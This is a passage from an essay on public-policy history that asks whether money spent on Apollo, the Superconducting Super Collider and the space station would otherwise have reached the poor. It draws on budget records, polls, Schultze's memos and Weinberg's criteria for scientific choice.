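Elon Musk's reply to Timnit Gebru about climate change makes the same mistake in the opposite direction. Even if extinction is the worst possible outcome, the next dollar might do more good if spent on the climate. Greaves and MacAskill accept a limit of this kind, saying they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its GDP on the best long-term work.

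## Apollo and poverty: where the money would have gone

Apollo, the American programme that put twelve people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, is the standard example in arguments about frontier work and present needs. It cost about $25 billion in the dollars of the time, when nearly a third of Black Americans were poor. Americans' present pride in Apollo, which defenders of frontier work often cite, does not show that critics of its cost were wrong about the money. Their complaint rests on the first two premises of the present-first objection, that Apollo and the poor drew on the same limited funds and that money withheld from Apollo would have reached the poor. Budget records and an official's recollections let us check both.

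### The critics and the march on the Cape

In his book *The Moon-Doggle* (1964), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that the race to the Moon was drawing money and skilled people away from needs such as health and education, that instruments could do most of the science for less money, and that the race let Americans put off dealing with problems at home. He wanted a slower, cheaper programme with more emphasis on useful satellites.

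President Kennedy had said something similar in private. In November 1962 he told NASA's head, James Webb, that "we've wrecked our budget, and all these other domestic programs," and that only beating the Soviet Union could justify it, according to a White House tape quoted in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003). Kennedy was exaggerating to put pressure on Webb, since NASA spent about 2% of the federal budget that year. But he evidently thought that space and domestic programmes competed for money.

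The best-known protest came on 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 launched. Ralph Abernathy, Martin Luther King Jr.'s successor as head of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led 25 poor families to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida with two farm wagons and four mules. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon, Many African Americans Sought Economic Justice Instead* puts the number of marchers at up to 150, while *Hundreds Demonstrated Against Poverty at Apollo 11 Moon Launch* (Bartels, 2019) gives a larger figure. Abernathy told Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, that a fifth of Americans could not afford basic needs such as food and housing. He asked Paine to let some of the marchers watch the launch and to put NASA's support and technical skill into the fight against poverty. Paine agreed, and asked Abernathy to pray for the astronauts.

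In a memo he dictated afterwards, Paine recorded telling Abernathy that if cancelling the launch could solve poverty, "then we would not push that button." He was probably sincere, but the offer meant little by then because NASA had already spent most of the money and cancelling the launch would have saved very little. Anyone who wanted to move money from Apollo to the poor had to do it in the annual budgets, either those of the previous seven years or those for later missions.

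As Launius tells it in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Civil Rights Activists Protest Apollo 11* (2019), Abernathy thought a great nation should both look after its poor and explore space, and that the United States had its priorities wrong. He had no objection to the astronauts and no real objection to the trip. In the terms of the previous section, he was arguing about weights rather than demanding absolute priority for the poor, which would have meant NASA waiting until poverty was over.

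### What the polls asked

Many Americans agreed with the critics. Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, found that throughout the 1960s between 45% and 60% thought the government was spending too much on space. He found only one poll in which a majority, 53%, thought Apollo was worth its cost, and it was taken in July 1969, the month of the landing. When the pollster Harris asked in April 1970 whether the landing had been worth $4 billion a year for nine years, 39% said yes and 56% said no, according to Konicki and Pethokoukis's *Do Americans Care About Space?* in The New Atlantis.

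Public support for Apollo in polls depended heavily on whether the question mentioned the cost. In May 1961 Gallup told people that sending a man to the Moon would cost an estimated $40 billion, "or an average of about $225 per person," and asked whether they wanted to spend it. *Pathways to Exploration* (National Research Council, 2014) reprints the question, and *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* (Pessimists Archive, 2025) reports that 33% were in favour and 58% against. The $40 billion estimate turned out to be far too high. In 1967 Harris found that 54% thought the space programme was not worth $4 billion a year, but the public split almost evenly on the goal of landing a man on the Moon, with 46% against and 43% for, as HuffPost reports from the polling archives. A 2003 survey isolated the effect of mentioning the cost. Support for a new Moon programme was 22 points lower when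 the question included the phrase "spending billions of dollars" (Edwards-Levy, *Would you go to the moon?*, 2026).

One survey came close to testing the present-first objection. In 1965 Harris asked people whether they would rather spend $4 billion a year on space or on something else, one alternative at a time. Each alternative won, with between 51% and 58% of the answers. This was one of the few surveys in which more people supported the space programme than opposed it, so some respondents must have liked the programme and still preferred to spend the money elsewhere.

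That is fairly good evidence of how people ranked the uses, but not of pass-through, because each time people were asked to imagine the whole sum moving to the alternative, an exchange nobody in Congress was proposing. The alternatives weren't all for the poor, either. For example, 57% preferred to spend the money on desalinating seawater. In a separate poll that October, which Launius charts, people ranked space against items that included slum clearance and an anti-poverty programme, but also another tax cut and paying down the national debt. The critics in Congress were divided in the same way. An article in Scientific American describes some as Democrats who wanted to expand social spending and others as Republicans who wanted a smaller budget. Together they might have stopped Apollo, but they would then have had to fight over the savings.

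Public approval of Apollo rose in the decades after the program ended. The National Research Council's *Public and Stakeholder Attitudes* (2014) reports that the share of respondents who said the Moon landing effort had been worth it went from 47% in 1979 to 66% in 1994 and 71% in 2009. By 2009 respondents were judging a success that cost them nothing more, and many were too young to have paid for it.

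### Stuhlinger's reply to Sister Mary Jucunda

Victoria Mares, who ran a poverty programme in Saginaw, Michigan, raised the objection in the *New York Times* in 1969. She compared the government to a man who spends his pay on a second set of electric trains while his children have no shoes or food. The man could buy shoes with the money if he didn't spend it on trains, but it is less clear that a government's budget works this way.

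The following year, a NASA scientist argued that it does not. Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun in Zambia, had written to Ernst Stuhlinger, associate director for science at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, to ask how he could propose spending billions on a voyage to Mars while children were starving. People mostly remember his reply, *Why Explore Space?* (Stuhlinger 1970), for its story about the invention of the microscope and its claims about spin-offs, but it also contains an argument about budgets that bears directly on pass-through.

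Stuhlinger explained that each department draws up its own budget and defends it before Congress, which approves money for specific items. NASA's budget can contain only items related to aeronautics and space. If Congress rejected one, the money would not become available for hungry children. The government "would simply not" collect it from taxpayers, unless another department had won approval for an increase that used it up. He estimated that a person earning $10,000 a year paid about $30 in taxes for space. For some of that to go to the hungry, the right department would have to request it and Congress would have to approve. Stuhlinger said he would support such a request and would not mind paying higher taxes for it.

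If he was right, money cut from NASA would have reached the poor only if somebody made a second decision to spend it on them, and that decision is the one worth campaigning for. His description of the procedure is accurate, since no fund for the hungry automatically received what NASA didn't spend. "Not levied" was too simple, though, because the government was often borrowing. In fiscal 1968 it ran a deficit of about $25 billion, so the immediate effect of a smaller space budget would have been a smaller deficit.

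Stuhlinger's argument is weakest at the word "unless." Congress votes on items separately, but presidents and committee chairmen also care about total spending. When they are trying to hold it down, cutting one programme can save another without anyone making a new request. Three years before Stuhlinger wrote, the White House and Congress had been trying to hold down total spending.

### The bargain of 1967 and 1968

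Charles Schultze, President Johnson's budget director from June 1965 to January 1968, described the budget fights of those years in a 1999 radio interview. The Space Review's *Astronauts, guns, and butter* prints the interview along with extracts from his memos. The memos are firmer evidence, because in the interview he was recalling events from thirty years earlier and hedged most of his figures.

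In 1966 the civilian space programme cost over $5 billion. The programmes Johnson called the war on poverty cost $1.8 billion, and federal aid to elementary and secondary schools cost about $2 billion. Early that year Schultze sent Johnson a list of possible cuts. The second-largest saving would have come from postponing the Moon landing until the 1970s and cancelling the projects that would follow it, but Johnson rejected this option.

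Then the cost of the Vietnam War grew. Schultze guessed that the war eventually added $20–25 billion a year to federal spending, three or four times the cost of the whole space programme. Johnson's economists wanted a tax increase to pay for it, but Johnson held back because he expected Congress to demand cuts in his new social programmes in return. Schultze suspected that Johnson also worried that a patriotic appeal for war taxes might strengthen the people who wanted to bomb more heavily, though he never heard Johnson say so. When Johnson finally asked for the increase in 1967, Congress insisted on spending cuts first, as he had feared.

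The administration agreed to cut about $2.5 billion. Schultze proposed to take about $350 million of that, or 14%, from space, which he remembered as slightly more than its proportional share. He also remembered that Johnson fought to keep the poverty programmes out of the cuts. In an August memo Schultze suggested giving up the goal of reaching the Moon by 1970 "in the name of competing national priorities," since NASA might miss the date anyway. He preferred to protect unmanned science, which he thought achieved more for the money, and to cut the astronauts' programmes.

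So the first premise held in 1967. The White House had to cut a fixed sum from the budget, and every dollar it took from space was one it didn't have to take from another programme. Stuhlinger's account of separate budgets leaves out this trade-off.

Schultze's figures allow only a rough estimate of how much of the saving protected the poor. If $350 million was slightly more than a proportional share for a space programme of about $5 billion, the programmes open to cutting must have come to about $40 billion. If Johnson had spared space, the other $35 billion of programmes would have had to give up a further $350 million. The war on poverty and the school programmes, at $3.8 billion together, made up about 11% of that $35 billion, so they would have lost about $38 million if the further cut had been spread proportionally. On this reckoning, about 11 cents of each dollar cut from space protected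 the poverty and school programmes, and the rest protected things like farm programmes, water projects and the Commerce Department.

The actual share of Apollo's money that would have reached the poverty programmes could have been lower, because Johnson was protecting those programmes anyway, or much higher, because they were what many in Congress most wanted to cut.

Even a figure as low as 11% doesn't defeat the objection, because the space programme's loss was small too. Schultze pointed out, laughing at his own forecast, that NASA spent even less in the following year than he had recommended and still reached the Moon in 1969. The money mattered more to the projects planned to follow Apollo, including a nuclear rocket that Schultze had opposed and the government later cancelled. At a pass-through of 11%, cutting such projects makes sense if a dollar does about nine times as much good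 in a poverty programme. Many reasonable people would have accepted that comparison for the nuclear rocket, but fewer would have for the landing itself.

Congress's decisions in the autumn of 1967 were less favourable to the poor than either man's plan. NASA had asked for $5.1 billion for fiscal 1968 and got about $4.6 billion, a cut of 10%. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the war on poverty, had asked for $2.06 billion and got $1.77 billion, a cut of 14%. Congress did not use what it saved on space to meet the poverty office's full request.

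Johnson got his tax increase on 28 June 1968, when he signed the Revenue and Expenditure Control Act. Four days earlier, police had cleared Resurrection City, the camp of plywood shelters from which Abernathy's Poor People's Campaign had been lobbying Washington for more help. The act put a 10% surcharge on income taxes and required the government to spend $6 billion less in fiscal 1969 than Johnson had planned. The spending cut exempted the Vietnam War, interest on the debt, Social Security pensions and veterans' benefits.

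This was about as close as American politics came to a true budget ceiling in that decade. NASA and most of the poverty programmes were both in the part of the budget that had to shrink, so advocates for the poor had good reason to want the cuts to fall on NASA, and many did. NASA spent about $470 million less in fiscal 1969 than the year before. Yet spending on education, job training and social services, the budget category that contained much of the war on poverty, also fell, from about $7.6 billion to $7.5 billion. Congress had exempted the Vietnam War, the most expensive competitor for funds, from the cuts.

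Schultze recalled little pressure from liberals in Congress to cut space spending in particular. He explained that many of them came from states that received NASA money.

### NASA and social spending from 1964 to 1975

The Office of Management and Budget's historical budget tables show what happened over the longer run. They group social spending under "human resources", which covers education and training, health, Medicare, income support, Social Security and veterans' benefits. Sums are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and percentages are shares of all federal spending.

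| Fiscal year | NASA | NASA's share | Human resources | Human resources' share | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 4.2 | 3.5% | 35.3 | 29.8% | 54.8 |
| 1965 | 5.1 | 4.3% | 36.6 | 30.9% | 50.6 |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% | 43.3 | 32.2% | 58.1 |
| 1967 | 5.4 | 3.4% | 51.3 | 32.6% | 71.4 |
| 1968 | 4.7 | 2.7% | 59.4 | 33.3% | 81.9 |
| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% | 66.4 | 36.2% | 82.5 |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 1.9% | 75.3 | 38.5% | 81.7 |
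| 1971 | 3.4 | 1.6% | 91.9 | 43.7% | 78.9 |
| 1972 | 3.4 | 1.5% | 107.2 | 46.5% | 79.2 |
| 1973 | 3.3 | 1.3% | 119.5 | 48.6% | 76.7 |
| 1974 | 3.3 | 1.2% | 135.8 | 50.4% | 79.3 |
| 1975 | 3.3 | 1.0% | 173.2 | 52.1% | 86.5 |

If every dollar that NASA lost between 1966 and 1975 had gone to social programmes, it would have paid for 2% of the increase in social spending. NASA's annual spending fell by $2.7 billion over that period, while annual social spending rose by $130 billion. Taken alone, the budget shares in the table seem to vindicate the protesters, because NASA's share fell by more than three quarters after 1966 and the share for social spending rose from a third to a half.

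Other causes explain most of that increase. More than two fifths of it came from Social Security and Medicare, which are funded largely by their own payroll taxes. A recession pushed up unemployment payments in 1975. Prices also rose by about two thirds over the period, though social spending more than doubled even after adjusting for inflation.

The figures cannot show where the savings went in any particular year, because federal money is pooled. From 1966 to 1969, NASA's spending fell by $1.7 billion, while social spending rose by $23 billion and defence spending rose by $24 billion. NASA's cuts equal about 7% of either increase, so the table supports equally well the claim that they paid for social spending and the claim that they paid for defence. Choosing between these claims requires knowing what Congress would have done if NASA had kept its money, and the account of the 1967 bargain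 is better evidence of that than the totals.

The table shows that social spending did not have to wait for the end of Apollo. In fiscal 1966, when NASA was spending more than ever before, social spending rose by $6.7 billion, which was more than NASA's entire budget.

Both sides can make Apollo look large or small by choosing what to compare it with. Its whole cost, spread over more than a decade, would have covered about seven months of social spending at the 1966 rate. But most social spending went on pensions and other established benefits. Abernathy's supporters were focused on the new programmes for the poor, and NASA cost about three times as much as the war on poverty.

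### What more money could have done

Even if Congress had spent all of Apollo's money on poverty, it might not have solved the problem. Paine told Abernathy that NASA's technical advances were "child's play" compared with the human problems Abernathy was working on. Schultze, who had no wish to flatter NASA, largely agreed. He called it "idiotic" to ask why a country that could send a man to the Moon couldn't teach people to read, since the two tasks are unrelated and teaching people to read can be harder.

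The economist Richard Nelson took that question seriously in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). He looked at three groups of experts who thought they had the answer. Policy analysts wanted governments to choose more rationally between programmes, scholars of organization wanted to reform the agencies that delivered them, and scientists wanted more research. Nelson thought each group saw part of the problem and overrated its own tools.

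Apollo's planners had advantages that a school board lacks. They had a single goal, and everybody would know whether they had reached it. The basic science existed, engineers could test each component before anyone depended on it, and almost nobody stood to lose if the rocket worked. People disagree about what a good school or nursery should achieve. Even where they agree, nobody may know a reliable way to achieve it, and a reform that helps one group often threatens the jobs or neighbourhood of another. Nelson studied the argument over public day care. He also examined the supersonic airliner and the breeder reactor, which the American government backed with poor judgement, so he did not think problems were easy just because they were technical.

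His argument weakens the third premise, that a dollar would have done more good for the poor, because a large sum spent on teaching methods that don't work does no more good than a small one. The argument also explains why "if we can put a man on the Moon" is a poor guide to what else a government can do.

But Nelson's point applies much better to reading than to hunger. A family that cannot afford food needs money or food, and the government already knew how to deliver both. In 1969 about 24 million Americans were officially poor. Dividing NASA's spending that year among them would have given each about $175, or around $700 to a family of four, for whom the poverty line was about $3,700. That would have lifted many of the families just below the line over it and fed many children, though it would not have ended poverty.

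Later policy supports this. In fiscal 1969 the food stamp programme, which helps poor families buy groceries, cost about $250 million, a seventeenth of what NASA spent. By 1975 Congress had expanded it to $4.6 billion, more than NASA's budget, and it reached about 17 million people. Congress also raised Social Security pensions several times, once by 20%, and poverty among people over 65 fell from 28.5% in 1966 to 15.3% in 1975. None of this required a breakthrough in social science. Paine's remark was fair about discrimination, bad schools and joblessness, but it made hunger sound more mysterious than it was.

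The government paid for these increases without first emptying NASA's budget, which supports what may be the protesters' best argument. Sylvia Drew, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund who later took the name Ivie, told the *New York Times* in July 1969 that the landing had proved that "we do what we want to do," so if America failed to end hunger and discrimination, it must not be committed to ending them. Fifty years later she told Smithsonian Magazine that the country had enough money in 1969 to do both but lacked the desire. She mentioned Watts, a poor district of Los Angeles, which had one grocery store at the time of its 1965 uprising and still had one in 2019.

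This conflicts with Mares's comparison with the electric trains, though people often hear the two as the same complaint. Mares assumed that the trains used up the money for the shoes. Ivie thought there was enough money for both Apollo and the poor. If that is right, the first premise fails, and cancelling Apollo would not have been necessary to help the poor. It would not have been enough either, since a Congress that didn't want to feed people could have kept the savings. On her reading, Apollo removed the excuse that the country couldn't afford to feed them. Stuhlinger could have agreed with nearly all of this. He too thought that feeding hungry children needed a separate vote, though he was much less angry that there hadn't been one.

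Her argument is limited because politicians may not vote for two things even when the country can afford both, and in 1967 and 1968 they plainly would not. Johnson wanted to fund at least his own programmes, and he still had to bargain.

### Artemis II

The argument returned in April 2026, when NASA sent a crew around the Moon on Artemis II, the first such flight since 1972. According to MEAWW's *Anthony Anderson slams Artemis II Moon mission as waste of money*, the actor complained that the country was at war and that he still saw homelessness and useful programmes without funding. A writer for the Union of Concerned Scientists loved the launch but noticed a "steady drumbeat" of people asking why their taxes had paid for it.

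They seem to be in a minority now. Ipsos (2026) polled 1,021 adults during the flight and found that 62% thought the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs, while 34% thought the costs were greater. When YouGov asked a week later whether space missions were a good use of taxpayers' money, 48% said yes and 30% said no. Men favoured the spending by 57% to 23%, while women were nearly evenly divided. YouGov also showed half of its respondents three photographs from the mission. Most liked the pictures, but seeing them made no difference to their views on the spending.

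The Planetary Society's *Artemis II hit Taylor Swift levels of fame. Now what?* concludes that Artemis has more public support than Apollo ever had. The society campaigns for space exploration, and its comparison is uncertain because neither of the April polls named a sum, while most of the Apollo questions did. In 2019, CBS asked both ways. When it mentioned no cost, 71% wanted to send astronauts back to the Moon. When it mentioned an extra $1.6 billion for NASA, 45% called that a good use of money and 52% wanted to spend it elsewhere. In the Ipsos poll, only 32% thought that landing astronauts on the Moon was extremely or very important, compared with 70% for monitoring the Earth's climate, weather and natural disasters.

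While the crew was still in space, the White House proposed a budget for fiscal 2027 that would cut NASA by 23%, or $5.6 billion, and raise defence spending by more than $400 billion. If Congress agreed, the cut to NASA would cover a little over 1% of the defence increase, and Anderson's unfunded programmes would still need a separate vote.

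## Rivalry inside science budgets: the Super Collider and the space station

Apollo competed with the war on poverty most directly in 1967 and 1968, when the White House and Congress were trying to hold down total spending. Since 1974 Congress has been supposed to set a total every year, and how it divides that total determines which programmes compete with each other. Two programmes can compete directly in one decade and hardly at all in the next if Congress moves one of them to a different committee.

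### How Congress divides the total

Science, housing and foreign aid depend mostly on discretionary spending, which Congress votes on each year. CRFB, a budget watchdog, explains that Medicare and Social Security are mandatory spending, which the government pays automatically according to formulas. Congress divides the discretionary money in four steps.

1. The House and Senate agree on a budget resolution, which sets a total for the coming fiscal year. The president does not sign it.
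2. The resolution gives the Appropriations Committee in each chamber a single sum to spend.
3. Each committee splits its sum among its subcommittees. There were 13 of these in the 1990s and there are 12 now.
4. Each subcommittee writes a bill that divides its share among the agencies it covers. If the bill exceeds the share, members can object and block it.

Suppose a subcommittee has $80 billion and one programme in its bill needs another $2 billion. The money has to come from other programmes in the same bill, unless the full committee makes a separate decision to take it from another subcommittee, which it can do because it may revise the subcommittees' shares during the year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress can easily spend the savings from a cancelled telescope on something else in the same bill, but moving them to another bill also requires a decision to revise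 the shares. Ernst Stuhlinger's claim that money cut from space would not reach the hungry therefore fits programmes in different bills much better than programmes in the same one.

In 1990 Congress tightened the ceilings to reduce the deficit. A new law capped discretionary spending, limited its growth to the rate of inflation and prohibited moving savings from defence to domestic programmes. The historian Daniel Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC*, writes that the caps made research funding "a zero-sum game." That is slightly too strong, because no rule fixed research's share, and physics could in principle have grown at the expense of highways. But physicists expected money for one project to come out of the budgets of others, and the Super Collider was by far the biggest project.

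### The Superconducting Super Collider

American physicists wanted to send two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 52-mile tunnel at Waxahachie, Texas, and study what their collisions produced. They hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle that the standard theory of matter predicted but nobody had seen. President Reagan endorsed the collider in 1987, and in 1989 Congress voted to build it.

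Its price kept rising. The estimates below come from Kevles and from APS's *October 1993*, a short history published by the American Physical Society.

| Date | Estimated cost | What the estimate covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $4.4 billion | The plan that officials showed Reagan |
| Later | $5.3 billion | The same plan with particle detectors |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | The total that Congress accepted |
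| About 1990 | $8.2 billion | A better and more reliable design, in 1990 dollars |
| May 1993 | Almost $11 billion | Completion three years later than planned |
| 1993 | $11.5 billion | Larger margins for safety and unforeseen costs |

President Clinton proposed the three-year delay. It would have raised the total cost but lowered the cost in each year, which is what an annual ceiling limits.

Some of the fiercest opponents of the Super Collider were physicists. Philip Anderson had won a Nobel Prize for his work on condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, which underlies the semiconductor industry. He argued that particle physics already received about ten times as much federal money per researcher as other fields. He told Congress in 1989 that "dollar for dollar" his own field had "spun off a lot more billions" and would continue to do so. When officials credited accelerators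 with making MRI scanners possible, another Nobel laureate, Nicolaas Bloembergen, replied that MRI would be "alive and well" even if Fermilab, the main American accelerator laboratory, had never existed.

Anderson was making the present-first objection within physics. He thought the collider and the rest of physics drew on the same money, and that the money would do more good in the rest of physics. His evidence for the second claim was weaker than it sounds. Particle physics received ten times as much money per researcher, which shows that it is expensive, and past spin-offs show what the average dollar achieved, but neither shows what an additional dollar would achieve in either field. He also belonged to the field that stood to gain. Still, many small laboratories could have used a few million dollars well, and the collider's supporters had exaggerated its practical benefits.

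He and his allies also did not want particle physics to stop. J. Robert Schrieffer, a Nobel laureate who called himself a "loyal opponent," said that the country could do without the collider but that giving up particle physics was "totally unacceptable."

The House rejected an attempt to cancel the Super Collider in 1991, by 251 votes to 165. In June 1992 it voted 232 to 181 to end the project, but the Senate saved it. The House voted against the collider again in June 1993, by 280 to 150, and the Senate supported it in September by 57 to 42. Negotiators from the two chambers then put the full funding into a larger energy and water bill. The House rejected their deal on 19 October by 282 to 143, and the Senate gave way.

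APS dates the decisive vote to 27 October and counts 283 members against the collider. Kevles' date must be right, because *It's Over* (1993), a notice the American Institute of Physics published on 22 October, reports that the negotiators had ended the project on 21 October. Both chambers still had to approve the whole bill the following week, which may explain APS's later date.

AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), published a few days afterwards, attributes the collider's defeat to its rising cost, pressure to reduce the deficit, poor bookkeeping and the lack of foreign money. The government had told Congress to expect about $1.7 billion from abroad, but by 1992 only India had pledged anything, $50 million in goods and services. The collider would have lost even without the new members elected to cut spending, whom many people also blamed. They opposed it by 81 to 32, and longer-serving members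 opposed it by 200 to 111. Kevles thinks the end of the Cold War mattered more, because Congress no longer saw physics as a matter of national security. Riordan's *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (2000) also stresses how the end of the Cold War affected deficits and science policy.

The collider's opponents, like Apollo's, disagreed about what to do with the savings. Many wanted a smaller budget. Others, Kevles found, objected to paying for a collider while Congress was cutting Medicare, nutrition, vaccination, education and the redevelopment of inner cities. Their complaint about priorities was reasonable, but the energy and water bill that funded the collider covered dams, harbours, nuclear weapons and energy research, not those programmes. Medicare was not discretionary spending at all. Cancelling the collider could help the programmes they named only if the appropriations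 committees moved the money into other bills.

Cancelling the collider freed no money in the first year for Anderson's colleagues or for children who needed vaccines. Congress had approved $640 million to build the collider in fiscal 1994, but used it to close the project down instead, including up to 90 days' pay for the staff. It also wrote off the $2 billion it had already spent and left almost 15 miles of empty tunnel under Texas.

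The later years are less clear. According to APS, the cancellation "did not lead to increased funding for other areas of physics," and the biggest beneficiary was the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because American physicists successfully lobbied for a larger part in it. APS gives no budget figures to support this. Kevles, writing just over a year after the vote, was more positive, noting that Congress had kept up substantial funding for many areas of basic physics and had paid for several new particle physics projects the year it cancelled the collider.

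Both accounts can be true, since a steady budget is not an increase. A steady budget also would not prove Anderson wrong. Finishing the collider would have cost about $9 billion more, or roughly $900 million a year for a decade, most of it federal money. Because spending caps barely grew, other programmes would have had to give up that money, and some of them were probably in physics. So the cancellation may have protected other physicists from cuts, though it didn't bring them the extra money some had hoped for.

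Particle physics also lost less from the Super Collider's cancellation than its leaders feared, because the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012. When others can do the work, the discovery is still made after a country withdraws, though it comes some years later and the country loses jobs and prestige.

### The space station in 1991

NASA's budget was in a different bill from the collider's, and it competed directly with social programmes for money. One subcommittee handled funding for NASA, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, veterans' programmes, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Science Foundation. In 1988 Charles Schumer of New York proposed moving $400 million from NASA to domestic programmes, arguing that every district had elderly people who were "desperate for housing" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

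In May 1991 the subcommittee dropped the planned space station to free money for other programmes. President Bush had requested $2 billion for the station in fiscal 1992. The subcommittee's chairman, Bob Traxler of Michigan, said "You can't do everything any more," according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Fought to Save Space Station*. The White House lobbied hard to get the money back. One of Bush's aides called the station an "investment in the future" and argued that technology improves life in the long term. Bush and his aides believed that social spending soothed problems without solving them.

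On 6 June the House restored the money by 240 votes to 173. California and Texas, which had many aerospace jobs, supplied 56 of those votes. Several leading Democrats who usually opposed Bush's priorities also helped, including Richard Gephardt, whose home city was home to the headquarters of one of the station's main contractors.

Because the subcommittee's share was fixed, the $2 billion had to come from elsewhere in the bill. The best-documented cut that day was to another part of NASA, although this looks like the clearest case of frontier work taking money from the poor. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *1991 Scorecard Vote* (1991), the amendment took $145 million, or 18%, from Mission to Planet Earth, a set of satellites for studying climate change. That was also frontier work, meant to help prevent a disaster.

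In July the Senate voted 64 to 35 against an amendment that would have cut the space station and used the money for other purposes (Voteview, *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 132*, 1991). Apollo's critics had seldom had such a clear vote on moving the money.

The final bill made deep cuts to NASA's other programmes to fund the station. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Approves $2 Billion for Space Station* reported that Congress cancelled an infrared telescope and removed almost all the money for an experimental aerospace plane. NASA received $14.3 billion in total, 3% more than the year before but $1.4 billion less than Bush had requested.

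*The Housing Bill* (Horowitz and Horowitz, 1991), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that housing also got less than Bush had requested, $23.8 billion instead of $25.5 billion. The station did not necessarily cause this. The housing secretary, Jack Kemp, was partly complaining about which housing programmes Congress had chosen. Congress gave his scheme to help poor tenants buy their homes $361 million, about 60% less than the request, but put $1.5 billion into grants for state and local housing projects. Still, money does seem to have been short. *Public Law 102-139* (1991) provided $2.45 billion towards the running costs of public housing but withheld $294 million of it, 12%, until late September 1992, just before the fiscal year ended, a kind of delay that pushes spending into the next year.

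Kemp asked Bush to veto the bill. Bush reportedly replied that the money for the station outweighed any faults in the housing budget. This is the best evidence that the poor lost something because of the station, since Bush gave up a fight for his own housing proposals to protect the station, though a veto might not have won Kemp the money.

The whole bill came to $80.9 billion. If Congress had dropped the station and spread its $2 billion proportionally over the rest of the bill, housing would have received roughly 30 cents of each dollar saved. The similar estimate of pass-through for the 1967 cuts to the space programme was 11 cents. Housing's share is larger here because fewer programmes were under the ceiling. It might have been larger still, since some veterans' benefits were mandatory and could not have received any of the savings, or smaller if NASA had kept more of the money for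 its other projects. At 30 cents, dropping the station to fund housing makes sense if a dollar does a little over three times as much good in housing as in the station. Someone who thought the station was poor science could easily have believed that.

NASA's defenders thought other programs were taking money from NASA. In a later debate, excerpted by AIP, George Brown, the chairman of the House science committee, denied that the station had taken money from other accounts. He said that if NASA did not exist, the appropriators "would have to invent it" to have more money for housing, veterans and the environment. He pointed out that they had just cut NASA's request by $700 million. Under a shared ceiling, both sides can make this complaint, because each can treat its full request as money it was owed.

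Congress abolished that subcommittee in 2005. NASA now shares a spending bill with the Commerce and Justice departments, and housing shares one with transportation. NASA and public housing are therefore no longer direct rivals, though the reorganization didn't change tenants' need for homes or the value of a space station.

### Weinberg's criteria

The space station had many of the same problems as the collider, but according to AIP, it survived the year the collider was canceled because it supported more jobs in more places. Jobs are a poor basis for choosing between scientific projects, and Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had tried to find a better one in his 1963 essay "Criteria for Scientific Choice," which NIH reprinted in its anthology *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*.

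Weinberg argued that if scientists refused to choose between fields, budget officials and politicians would do it for them. He thought the usual panels of experts were bad at choosing because "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same." A panel of oceanographers can tell whether a project is good oceanography, but it will nearly always recommend more oceanography.

Weinberg proposed two internal criteria, which specialists can judge: whether a field is ready for rapid progress and whether the people in it are good. He gave more weight to three external criteria. Technological merit is a field's usefulness for a worthwhile practical goal. Social merit is its contribution to human welfare and values, including cooperation between countries. Scientific merit is how much it helps neighbouring sciences, so he wanted scientists from those fields to judge it. He applied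 the criteria to five fields.

| Field | Readiness and people | Value to other sciences | Value to technology and society | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Excellent | Excellent | Very high | As much money as it can use |
| High-energy physics | Excellent | Poor | Almost no direct value | Too expensive for one country's benefit |
| Nuclear energy | Good | High | Very high | Strong support |
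| Behavioural sciences | Good people, unclear how to proceed | They help one another | Very high | Worth supporting, but small sums for now |
| Manned space flight | Good people, unknown dangers | Low | Low, apart from prestige and possible military use | Compare it with schools and roads |

Weinberg was happy for society to support small projects that scored nothing on the external criteria, just as it supports artists. The low marks for high-energy physics mattered to him because accelerators cost a great deal and occupied brilliant people who could have helped other sciences. He would have graded an accelerator higher if East and West had built it together. On these criteria the Super Collider was a weak candidate, since its supporters wanted it partly to restore American leadership. The European machine that replaced it was a stronger candidate.

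In a second essay in 1964, Weinberg argued against setting one budget for "science as a whole." He thought money for applied research should come from the budget for the problem it is meant to solve, where it competes with other ways of solving that problem. If a government has $200 million a year to slow population growth in India, research into a better contraceptive competes with handing out existing ones, not with research on the genetic code. By the same rule, research on preventing an AI catastrophe would compete first with other means of preventing one, such as inspections. Whether society should spend more on that goal and less on feeding people would be a separate question. Weinberg agreed with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin that politicians have to settle such questions.

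Weinberg admitted that separate budgets do not remove all rivalry. An electrical engineer building an accelerator cannot design control systems for rockets at the same time.

Particle physicists objected that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will help other sciences, and asked for time to prove their worth. Weinberg accepted that this was a real difficulty. The physicists who discovered nuclear magnetic resonance could hardly have known that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules. But he answered that governments have to choose anyway when the projects are expensive. In *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), published in Physics Today, the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who was then running CERN, accepted all three of Weinberg's external criteria but still could not fully agree with him.

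The criteria also have no weights, so a funder cannot use them to decide how much scientific merit would make up for a lack of social merit. Two honest judges can give the same grades and choose different projects. The grades themselves depend on the judge. Weinberg confessed to a "passion" for nuclear energy, his own field, and predicted that the country could develop breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, within 10 to 15 years at a tenth of the cost of manned space flight, but Congress cancelled the main American breeder project in 1983.

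### Foreign aid and science in 2025 and 2026

Critics of space spending often mention hunger abroad. If cuts to science paid for foreign aid, or the reverse, one budget should tend to rise when the other falls, but in 2025 the White House tried to cut both.

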